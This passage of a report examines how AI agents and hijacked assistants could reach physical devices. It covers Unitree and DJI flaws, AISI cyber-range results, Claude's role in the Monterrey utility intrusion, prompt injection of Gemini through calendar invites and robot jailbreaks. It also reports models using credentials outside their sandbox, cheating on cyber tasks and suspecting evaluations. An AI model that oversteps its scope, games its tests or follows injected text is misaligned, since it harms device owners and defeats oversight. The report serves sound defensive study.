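In a second experiment, the researchers ran an AI agent on the G1's computer. The agent listed the robot's connections, looked for weaknesses and prepared an attack on Unitree's cloud. The cloud refused an anonymous login and, for ethical reasons, the researchers did not let the agent use the robot's credentials. The experiment showed that an agent could plan an attack from inside a robot, but not that the attack would have worked. Alias Robotics develops the agent and recommends AI-based defences, so it has a commercial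 interest in the conclusion.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also called the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. They told Unitree about their findings before publishing. In a statement on September 29, Unitree mentioned "network-related issues", which may or may not have meant the data reports.

### The G1 EDU flaws of August 2026

On August 27, 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take complete control of the G1 EDU humanoid robot. One worked from the robot's local network and the other from within Bluetooth range, without a password. Paganini (2026) reported in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Laflamme had spent about three months on the work.

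The Bluetooth attack relied partly on a mistake in Unitree's cloud. Each robot had its own secret key, an improvement on using the same keys for the whole fleet. But the cloud gave a robot's key to anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot.

This time Unitree responded well. It added the ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme's report, and paid him bounties of $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the other. Laflamme described working with the company as close to ideal.

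The cloud fix protected every robot at once and required nothing from owners. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), it prevented people from obtaining the keys of robots they did not own. Owners could still obtain their own robots' keys, and the underlying Bluetooth faults remained in the firmware. When Laflamme published, nobody had confirmed a firmware version that fixed either flaw.

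Two months later, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) described another flaw, this one in the Go2, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10. No one was known to have exploited it at the time.

### How far a robot worm could spread

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one device to another without human help. As of early December 2026, no public report describes a worm spreading among robots outside a demonstration. Rescana, a security company, found no sign that criminals or state-backed groups had used the August flaws.

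At GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, a team hijacked a humanoid robot with spoken commands. The robot then passed the attack by short-range wireless to a second robot that was not connected to the network, according to an Interesting Engineering report quoted in Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*. The team controlled the second robot within minutes. Laflamme's attack could also spread from one G1 to another, but he tested it on only two robots in the same room.

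A longer chain of infections would depend on how close together the robots are. An outbreak dies out if each infected robot infects fewer than one other on average. It would usually stop at a laboratory that owns a single G1, because Bluetooth rarely reaches beyond the building. A warehouse or campus with dozens of robots would be more vulnerable. Unitree's cloud fix should also make it harder for such an infection to pass between robots with different owners.

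An attack through the manufacturer's cloud would work at any distance. Three researchers, most of them from the Chinese security company Darknavy, announced one in December 2025 at a hacker congress in Hamburg. According to Qu's *Skynet Starter Kit*, they could control any Unitree robot connected to the internet by combining a cloud flaw with other weaknesses. heise online's *39C3* described recorded demonstrations on individual robots and called a network of thousands of hijacked robots a theoretical possibility.

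The same team took over a G1 through the radio link to its handheld controller. Unitree replied that it could fix this only in its next generation of hardware. Owners of existing robots would therefore have no update to install, even if the update channel was secure.

### The DJI vacuums

In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his Romo, a robot vacuum made by the Chinese drone company DJI, with a PlayStation controller. He works on AI strategy for a holiday rental company and is not a security professional. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and built his own app. About 7,000 vacuums responded to the app, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*.

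DJI has confirmed that its products were involved and that the cause was a "backend permission validation issue". Azdoufal had extracted the token that proved he owned his vacuum. DJI's servers accepted it as proof that he was a customer but did not limit him to his own device. The AI tool saved him much of the technical work of building the app, but his access to other devices came from the server flaw.

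On February 10, Azdoufal showed The Verge what he could still do. In nine minutes, his laptop collected data from 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries. Counting DJI's portable power stations, which are large batteries, he had access to more than 10,000 devices. It is unclear whether he could have controlled the power stations. A Verge reporter gave him the serial number of a colleague's vacuum. With it, he could tell that the vacuum was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the home.

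The evidence that he could control strangers' vacuums is weaker. Azdoufal said he could drive them and use their cameras and microphones, and that he had tested this with a friend. But DJI had blocked those functions before the demonstration, so the reporter saw live video only from Azdoufal's own vacuum. DJI conceded that outsiders could in theory have watched live video. It said this had happened extremely rarely, and that the activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions".

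DJI and Azdoufal disagree about who found the flaw first. In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI said it found the flaw during a routine internal review in late January. It said that two independent researchers later reported the same flaw through its bounty programme, according to DroneDJ (2026). Azdoufal does not believe that DJI found it alone.

DJI installed a first patch on February 8 but missed some of its servers. On February 10 it told The Verge that it had already resolved the issue, about half an hour before thousands of vacuums appeared on Azdoufal's screen. A second patch that day covered the remaining servers, and owners did not have to do anything. Azdoufal said that other flaws remained, including one so serious that The Verge did not describe it. In *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*, DJI has since advertised end-to-end encryption and a requirement that owners consent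 to remote viewing. It also plans to add a mode that keeps video and maps off the internet.

DJI pointed out that it had always encrypted the connection between the vacuums and its servers. Encryption protects the data from outsiders who intercept it on the way, but it doesn't stop the server from sending the data to the wrong customer.

Unitree's cloud had much the same flaw, and Forescout found it in solar companies' clouds too. The flaw removes the limit that should confine a household AI assistant to one home. With Azdoufal's token, a hijacked assistant could have reached thousands of homes without breaking into anything.

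The US government cited this case, along with the Go1 service and the September 2025 flaw, when it restricted new foreign-made robots in July 2026, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

### What a hijacked robot could do

A robot vacuum can spy on a household but can hardly hurt anyone. According to The Verge, hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 and used them to chase pets and shout racist insults. This was real misuse rather than a demonstration, and the harm was mainly fear and loss of privacy.

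Walking robots are more dangerous. The Go2 weighs 15 kilograms, moves at more than 2.5 metres per second and lasts up to two hours on a charge, according to RobotShop's *Supercar Blondie Visits Unitree Robotics*. At that speed it could knock over a child or a frail adult, because it would hit them with about 47 joules of energy, as much as if it had fallen about 30 centimetres.

The G1 humanoid is heavier, at about 77 pounds (35 kilograms) according to Popular Science's *Worryingly bendy humanoid robot can crush nuts, slice Coke bottles* and about 90 pounds (41 kilograms) according to Laflamme. He warned that an attacker could turn off its collision detection and other safety checks, and that the robot could do serious damage by running into a child or even stepping on someone's toe. The Hamburg researchers modified a G1's firmware so that the robot punched a test dummy hard when it heard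 a code word. Nobody was hurt in these demonstrations, which did not test how well a robot could chase someone trying to get away.

People can also usually stop such a robot. Two adults could probably hold down or carry a G1, and anyone who can leave the room and shut the door is fairly safe. A robot that keeps moving will run out of power within hours unless it reaches a charger or somebody charges it. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, wrote in 2026 that Unitree's humanoids have had a reputation for imperfect reliability. A misaligned AI agent using them without human help would therefore probably have trouble keeping them working.

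There are not many of them either. SemiAnalysis reported in mid-2026 that Unitree might soon ship its 10,000th humanoid. Robots Asia's *Unitree G1 Humanoid* counted more than 5,500 G1s shipped in under two years, which is consistent with that figure. The Hamburg researchers claimed that Unitree had sold over 50,000 G1s by the end of 2025, which is too many to fit SemiAnalysis's figure unless they were also counting robot dogs. Even 50,000 would be far fewer than the 470,000 solar systems that Sungrow's administrator accounts could control.

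The number of devices also matters less for robots than for inverters. Inverters in different towns feed the same grid, so switching off thousands of them at once creates one large disturbance. Thousands of hijacked robots in different towns would cause many separate incidents, each limited to what one machine could reach. The harm could add up at a single site, such as a warehouse that had to stop work when its robots failed. An attacker could also make a whole fleet unusable by corrupting its firmware, which would be expensive at around $20,000 for each G1.

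For now, a compromised AI agent could probably gain more from a robot's cameras, microphones and network connection than from its strength. The Go1 service could give an attacker access to an otherwise protected network, and AHA! noted that police and military forces sometimes use these robots. A robot that sends out video and audio while behaving normally could go unnoticed for months, while a physical attack would attract attention immediately.

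## What AI agents have done against industrial networks and devices

In November 2026, two OpenAI models acting without human guidance broke into a simulated company network that British government testers had spent five months building and securing. Attackers have also used AI models in real intrusions, including one at a Mexican water utility, but investigators found no sign that anyone had gained control of the utility's machinery.

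### The Zero Energy test

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the simulated network. It comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Zero Energy is the hardest so far of AISI's cyber ranges, which are practice networks for attacks. Despite its name, it imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, not a power plant.

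The network has separate areas for office work, administration and research. The models had to gain administrator control of the research area without any advice from AISI on how to do it. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one contained no weak path for models to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

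GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, or about $11 an hour. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI saw the models form hypotheses about the defended services, test those hypotheses and build their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that a model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in 20. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be due to chance.

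Several conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with them. The network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI was responding to intrusions, so the models could work for many hours undisturbed. An error in the setup also let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that, unlike a real company's network, this one was small, had no real users and used none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

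The lack of defenders is probably the biggest of these advantages, since a security team would have had most of a day to notice a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run. The setup error matters less if the attacker is a compromised agent, because a company's own agent is already inside its network. AISI also noted that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

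*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real systems that the security company Irregular carried out with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The challenges vary widely in difficulty so that the set can also measure later models. Even so, the result shows that a model can win every completed run on one hardened network and fail most of the challenges in a broader collection.

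### Tests on industrial equipment

Company networks consist mostly of office computers and servers running widely used software, which is covered extensively in AI models' training data. Industrial networks also contain controllers that run pumps, valves or turbines, often with specialised software. An intruder who wants to cause a physical effect has to find the right controller and work out what it does to the process.

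AISI also has a cyber range for industrial attacks, called Cooling Tower. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps in an attack on a company network. In Cooling Tower's 7-step industrial attack, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

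AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. The same version completed the 32-step company attack in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the two rates could be chance, though earlier models had also got further on the company network.

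Both ranges were easier than Zero Energy. They were small and undefended, and the models started with access to the network. AISI wrote that its evidence could not show how these abilities would carry over to defended real-world systems.

The skill of the person running the model made little difference. In the paper's tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, improved performance by up to 59%, and the operator only had to pay for more usage. The researchers saw no point at which extra tokens stopped helping.

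The American consultancy Booz Allen let AI models operate physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and chose the objectives itself, so the perfect score means little on its own. The models' ability to work with unfamiliar industrial systems and find another route when blocked is more informative.

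According to a report described in Jones (2026), *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, Claude could help hackers develop attacks on controllers that water utilities and other industries use. This test is evidence of what a person can do with a model's help, while Zero Energy and Cooling Tower measured what models can do alone.

For fleets of inverters or robots, agents' results on company networks may matter more than their results on industrial ones. The accounts that could control 470,000 Sungrow systems and the faulty permission check that exposed DJI's vacuums were both part of cloud services. An agent that took over such a service would not need to understand the controller in each device, because the manufacturer's software already translates simple commands into the instructions the device needs.

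### The Monterrey water utility

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is the most detailed public account of AI in a real attack on a utility. In January 2026, an unidentified attacker got into the office network of the water and drainage company that serves Monterrey, Mexico, during a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, which had also worked on the Polish attacks, to examine the part concerning the utility. The report is based on more than 350 items, mostly AI-written attack scripts.

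The attacker set the tasks, and AI models did much of the work. Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and kept improving them based on the results. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the collected data and wrote reports in Spanish. TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks* attributes about 75% of the commands run remotely during the campaign to AI. This figure is a better measure of how much work the AI did than of how much control it had, since one human instruction can lead to hundreds of commands.

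The attacker had asked Claude to map the office network and had not asked it to look for industrial equipment. Claude found a server connecting the office network to industrial systems, recognised what it was and recommended it as a priority target, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude then directed two rounds of automated password guessing. Every guess failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere.

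The attack succeeded on the office network but failed on the industrial side, where Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached a control system. Claude had tried default passwords among others, so the utility had apparently not left them in place, the mistake that exposed the Polish wind and solar farms.

Dragos considered none of the techniques new. It was more concerned that Claude had cut days or weeks of programming to hours, and that Claude's knowledge of industrial systems had made up for the attacker's apparent lack of it. A utility that relied on intruders not recognising its control equipment has lost some of that protection.

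Dragos also wrote that its investigations had not found AI systems compromising and disrupting infrastructure on their own. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and would benefit from more alarm about AI, which makes this statement more credible. WaterISAC, the American water sector's body for sharing security information, similarly called AI-enabled attacks "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated" in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*.

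These assessments may soon be outdated. The Mexican campaign ended in February 2026, when no model in AISI's paper had completed more than three of the seven steps on the industrial range. The attacker used much weaker models than those that solved Zero Energy nine months later.

### Government warnings about AI-written attack tools

On August 19, 2026, several US agencies warned of an active threat to Siemens industrial controllers. NSA (2026) described attackers who were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to study controllers in the United States and develop ways to attack them. They targeted sectors including energy generation and distribution, water treatment and chemical processing.

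The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* explains that the activity was mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks, though its headline suggests otherwise. The hackers' only known use of AI was to write code. AI probably also wrote the script that CERT Polska found at the Polish manufacturing company. Nothing in the warning suggests that an AI model picked the targets.

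CISA later published a guide on attackers who use AI frameworks, software that lets models carry out much of a break-in automatically. Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026) reports that incidents had affected federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The frameworks look for known flaws and weak configurations, so CISA gave the standard advice to install patches and review which services are open to the internet. These incidents are not evidence that AI reached industrial equipment, because an intrusion at an infrastructure operator may stop at its office computers, as it did in Monterrey.

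### Ability and inclination

In Monterrey, the attacker was Claude's operator, so Claude was not a compromised agent. Claude did suggest the industrial server, but as a way to carry out an intrusion that a person had ordered. Zero Energy likewise measured what models can do when told to attack. Neither case shows how likely an agent would be to attack a system without such an order.

In November 2026, Anthropic published results from tests of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain what a model does. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

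OpenAI reported a similar improvement, finding GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to do, so by these measures the more able model was also better behaved. A model's ability can increase while its inclination to misbehave decreases, and a high score on a cyber range is not in itself a sign of bad intent.

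AISI found that all five models it examined for cheating tried to get around the rules of its cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Breaking a rule to finish an assigned task is much less serious than attacking a power grid, but it could be enough to cause harm in a device fleet. For example, an agent under pressure to finish an update might use an administrator's password it came across to skip the staged release that would have limited the effects of a mistake.

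Tests like Anthropic's can show that a model sometimes crosses a boundary, and whether a new version does so less often than the last under the same conditions. They can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because testers choose situations that give the model an opportunity to overstep. In real work, such opportunities may be rarer or take forms that nobody thought to test.

A low rate per scenario can also add up. If an agent that manages inverters had one comparable opportunity to overstep each day and took it 3.1% of the time, independently each day, the chance of at least one overstep in 30 days would be 1 − 0.969^30, or about 61%. Real opportunities would not be independent, and most oversteps would probably do no damage, but a company still could not treat 3.1% as nearly zero for an agent that works all year.

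A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and acknowledged that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore reflect better recognition of tests, although this does not prove that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

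People or companies started all the incidents described so far with inverters, modems, routers, industrial controllers and robots, either deliberately or by mistake. In none of them did an AI agent take over a fleet on its own initiative. Referring to an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face". This wording suggests that another model was involved, but OpenAI did not say whether anyone had instructed that model, and did not mention physical devices.

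### What remains hard for software alone

Unfamiliar hardware used to be a strong defence. Security experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) say that industrial systems demand expertise and effort that often discourage hackers, but that AI is dramatically lowering that barrier. The Booz Allen test supports this view, as does the Monterrey attack, in which Claude researched the manufacturer's documentation for a product the attacker had not asked about. AI models similarly helped Jakkaru's researchers with the firmware of a microinverter.

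However, manuals describe a product, not how a particular plant uses it. The same model of controller may run a cooling pump at one site and a ventilation fan at another. An agent could find out what a controller runs only if the plant's files record it.

The lack of any network connection is a more durable obstacle, because even a very capable agent can't send a command to a disconnected machine. For example, to change the software of the VDL bus that Ruter tested, an agent would have needed a person to visit the bus. Partial isolation gives weaker protection, because a controller without internet access may still be reachable from an office computer that has it. The Monterrey server was a link of this kind.

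An agent can also destroy its own access to a device. If it corrupted the firmware so badly that the device no longer started, it could cause an outage, but it could not send the device any more commands.

Physical processes are also difficult to learn by trial and error, the method the models used to solve Zero Energy. A failed login takes seconds and usually leaves the computer unchanged, but a boiler or a water system may take minutes or hours to respond, and a wrong guess could trip a safety device or bring staff to the machine. An attacker also can't reset a power grid after a failed attempt, as testers can with a cyber range.

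Sensors also give only a partial view. An agent may see a valve reported as closed without knowing whether the valve has stuck. The uncertainty is much greater for a whole grid. An agent planning a blackout would face the same doubts about voltage as DNV did, and would probably have worse data.

These obstacles protect a single complex plant better than they protect a fleet of inverters, because the vendor cloud shows within minutes whether a command worked. An agent with a manufacturer's permissions could switch the inverters off even if it could not predict how the grid would respond.

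## AI assistants that already control physical devices

In 2025, three researchers used a calendar invitation to make Google's AI assistant, Gemini, turn on a boiler and open the windows in an apartment. The assistant already had permission to operate these devices, so the researchers did not need to break into them. Solar companies have since announced similar assistants for home batteries and car chargers, and at least one robot dog takes spoken orders through a language model. By manipulating the assistant, an outsider can avoid most of the obstacles in a network attack on such a device.

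### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and may mistake one for the other. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, but current language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types instructions into the assistant, from indirect injection, in which the attacker hides them in material such as documents or invitations. Indirect injection is the bigger worry for device owners because the attacker doesn't need access to the assistant, only a way to put text where the assistant will read it.

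Jailbreaking, a related technique, gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. According to *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), the two often overlap, and a robot's prompt includes what the robot sees and hears. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) lists QR codes, visible text and voices among the ways hostile instructions could reach a robot.

### The calendar invitation

In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair tested Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. In Gemini, a central model planned each task, and separate agents did jobs such as reading the calendar or operating home devices. As a safeguard, only the central model could start another agent. But the calendar agent had to pass its results to the central model, so when the user asked only about upcoming events, the central model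 also received the hostile text in the title of a calendar invitation.

The attacker needed the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. The researchers described 14 kinds of attack, including deleting appointments, leaking emails and streaming video of the user. Three affected the home by turning on the boiler, switching the lights and opening the windows. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) described the lights going out in a Tel Aviv apartment while smart shutters rolled up from four windows. If the study's "windows" were these shutters, the attack exposed the rooms to view but did not necessarily give a burglar a way in.

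Nassi and colleagues rated each attack by how much harm it could do and how easily someone could carry it out. They rated opening the windows critical, mainly because of the loss of privacy, and controlling the boiler and lights high. About seven in ten attacks were rated high or worse. Nearly all were rated "very likely", meaning that an attacker needed only a laptop, modest skills and less than a day's preparation. The rating did not predict how often attacks would happen. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* described such attacks at the time as "exceedingly rare".

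### Google's fixes and a second attack

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025, and Google deployed its fixes before they published. Gemini now asks for explicit approval before potentially risky actions, including device control. Google also improved its filters for hostile instructions and suspicious links. In its reply, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos demonstrating them.

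Nassi and colleagues estimated that a full set of defences would lower the risk from the windows attack to medium, and from the boiler and lights attacks to low. They did not test this by attacking a defended system, and the estimate depends heavily on their assumption that the attacker would need doctoral-level AI skills. They scored six factors from 0 to 3, and the average after the defences was 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack stops counting as "unlikely". If a computing graduate's skills were enough, the average would be 1.33 and the risk from the windows attack would return to high. An AI model could plausibly make up that difference in skill.

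SafeBreach, the security company where one of the researchers works, soon found another way to make Gemini control smart home devices. Hostile text in ordinary message notifications could get past Google's safeguards, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*. SafeBreach reported the flaw in August 2025, and Google patched it in November by improving its filters.

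The first fixes had therefore blocked particular attacks without removing the underlying weakness. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, acknowledged that Google cannot solve this problem once and move on. He wrote that training had reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini, but gave no figures.

### How researchers got robots to obey harmful requests

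In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) introduced RoboPAIR, a program that uses language models to reword a harmful request until a robot's model accepts it. They tested it on Nvidia's Dolphins self-driving model, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot and the Unitree Go2 robot dog. They chose seven harmful tasks for each system, such as hitting a person, and tried each five times.

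When the researchers asked plainly, the driving model complied in 5 of 35 attempts, the Jackal in 1 and the Go2 in 3. With RoboPAIR, all three complied every time. Simple rewording by hand worked on the Go2 in 34 of 35 attempts, so its refusals offered little protection even against someone without RoboPAIR. The driving model only produced plans from video clips, but the Go2 physically carried out the actions.

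The Go2's assistant could call 24 functions, including one that switched off the robot's obstacle avoidance. The researchers got the assistant to call that function, after which the robot would walk into anything in its path. Unitree had given the language model control over a safety feature that should have prevented the model's mistakes from causing collisions.

Judging safety is also harder for a model controlling a robot than for a chatbot, because whether an action is safe depends on the surroundings. Walking forward, for example, can be dangerous if somebody is in the way. In *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used harmless-sounding instructions to produce harmful actions in simulators and on a real robot arm. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes a different failure, in which a model refuses a request in words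 but still generates the commands to carry it out. A safety filter therefore has to check the commands and their likely effects as well as the conversation.

### Tests on newer models

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on pictures of scenes that a robot or self-driving car might encounter. The models refused 88% to 98% of plainly harmful requests, close to the 86% to 97% that the three systems refused in 2024, though the requests were different.

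Resistance to RoboPAIR had improved only partly. RoboPAIR succeeded against Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 between 17% and 81% of the time, depending on the set of scenes. The researchers ran the attacks only on this model, which had refused the fewest plain requests, so the other four models might have resisted better.

They also tested two defences. RoboGuard, which checks plans against safety rules, cut RoboPAIR's success from 81% to 31% on the researchers' own scenes but barely changed it on another set. A safety prompt from Google researchers helped in most cases, but it raised RoboPAIR's success on driving scenes from 70% to 82%. In all these tests the models only had to accept or deny a request about a still picture, so an accepted request does not mean that a robot would have completed the task.

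Written notes can also mislead a robot. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a table with a printed note in view, where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. Across 20 hostile notes, GPT-4o did what the note's writer wanted in 27% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5%. The models differed in how often they attended to the note and in how often they then followed it. Hiding all text from the model was one of three defences that substantially reduced the risk, but it could disable a robot that has to read labels.

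The evidence has two large gaps. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) shows that researchers have tested many of the newer attacks mainly in simulation. None of these tests included the models that solved AISI's Zero Energy network, so the results don't show how well the strongest current models would resist these attacks.

### What companies now let agents do

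Grid operators mostly use agents as advisers. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, uses agents to examine requests to take power plants and lines out of service. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro reports that the agents analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system. Human reviewers make the final decisions. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan had set the same rule for the operator's earlier pilot in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*.

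Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an agent for electricity distributors that chooses and runs grid analyses, then recommends actions to a human operator, who makes the final decision. Argonne National Laboratory has developed a similar "co-pilot" called GridMind. A compromised agent of this kind cannot switch anything itself, but it could cause harm by giving bad advice or by leaving out a warning that the operator relied on it to give.

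Home energy companies give their agents more direct control. Sigenergy (2026), a Chinese maker of solar and battery systems, announced SigenAgent in June 2026 as a software upgrade for its existing storage and charging products. One of its agents plans a household's energy use and acts only after the user confirms. Another optimises when batteries charge and discharge as prices change. Sigenergy says users keep the final decision, but also that the system works autonomously around the clock. It does not say whether the battery agent needs approval for each action or only for a general goal.

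The inverter maker SolaX (2026) announced an assistant, XAgent, which it had not released as of July. XAgent is meant to schedule car charging, read an inverter's settings and ask permission when something important changes. In one of the company's examples, XAgent finds that a low limit on exports to the grid is holding back production, but advises the owner to ask an installer to change it. However, SolaX said in June that XAgent could call tools for "parameter configuration and device settings". It is unclear whether the software blocks XAgent from changing the export limit or XAgent is only instructed not to change it.

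None of these companies describes an agent that can write or release firmware. But SigenAgent's launch shows that a manufacturer can use its update channel to add a device-controlling agent to products that people bought without one.

### One home or the whole fleet

An agent that controls one home can do little to the grid, but attackers could target many homes at once. Nassi and colleagues pointed out that sending a hostile invitation to more people takes almost no extra effort.

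Suppose 200,000 homes each have a 10-kilowatt battery and use the same assistant. If a hostile message worked in 5% of them, the attacker would control 10,000 batteries, or 100 megawatts. An attacker who hijacked just one agent with the manufacturer's access could reach all 200,000, or 2 gigawatts.

Assistants in different homes may also depend on the same model. XAgent's language processing will run online, so its users will presumably share a model on servers that SolaX controls or rents. A faulty change to that model, or a misaligned goal in it, could affect every home that uses it without anyone sending a hostile message.

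An agent inside the firmware release process could also remove the limits built into a device. An outsider might be able to hijack the agent through text it reads, such as a customer's bug report. Releasing firmware normally takes much longer than flipping a switch in a home, which gives reviewers time to notice a problem. That time helps only if the agent does not also run the tests and approve the release. Splitting signing authority among several people would prevent the agent from approving firmware alone.

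### Three defences and their costs

Narrow permissions limit the damage a hijacked or misaligned agent can do. A manufacturer could let a home assistant schedule charging but not change grid settings. This is less convenient for the owner, who would have to call an installer for some changes. Narrow permissions also cannot prevent misuse of the functions a home assistant needs for its normal work, such as opening shutters.

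Combining permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous. If an assistant reads strangers' messages and also controls the boiler, strangers have an indirect way to control it too. Google now has rules about which tools Gemini may use in sequence. Nassi and colleagues advised owners to switch off functions they do not need, but thought the developer should provide most of the protection because few owners are security experts.

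Human confirmation can stop an action the agent should not have proposed. But it interrupts people, and few owners would want to approve battery trades through the night. An owner who approves only a general plan leaves a compromised agent free to act within it. People may also approve requests out of habit. Eurelectric reports that operators accept 70% to 85% of the Enline agent's recommendations, which could mean that the advice is good or that operators do not check it closely. A hijacked agent might also describe its action misleadingly, so the confirmation screen should show the actual command, not just the agent's summary.

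Fixed limits in the device work even if the model and the owner both make a mistake. SolaX, for example, plans to keep battery protection running locally without an internet connection. The agent must not be able to alter these limits, as it can with the Go2's obstacle avoidance. Fixed limits also make legitimate changes harder, such as when Enphase remotely updated inverter settings in Hawaii.

A device that obeys all its limits can still do harm. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes attacks that hijack a robot's mission without breaking any safety rule, and others that keep a robot stopped with false but plausible warnings. Similarly, each inverter can switch off safely, but thousands switching off together may disturb the grid. To address this, a manufacturer could limit how many devices an agent can command within an hour, though this would also slow urgent repairs.

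## Physical devices in published threat models of autonomous AI

Most published work on how people could lose control of AI is about software, such as models that deceive their developers, copy themselves or sabotage research. It rarely mentions fleets of inverters or robots. The main exception is *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, which warns that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile state, a criminal or a misaligned AI.

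### Where machines appear in the research

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by experts from many countries, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave them access and opportunity. The report lists seven relevant abilities, including planning, deception, persuasion and self-copying, but not operating machinery. It mentions energy grids only when discussing deployment, as an example of a critical environment.

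That placement makes sense because a fleet of inverters is something people connect to an AI, not one of the AI's abilities. But the review doesn't explain how an AI would get from a computer network to a grid, and it acknowledges that detailed threat models are lacking.

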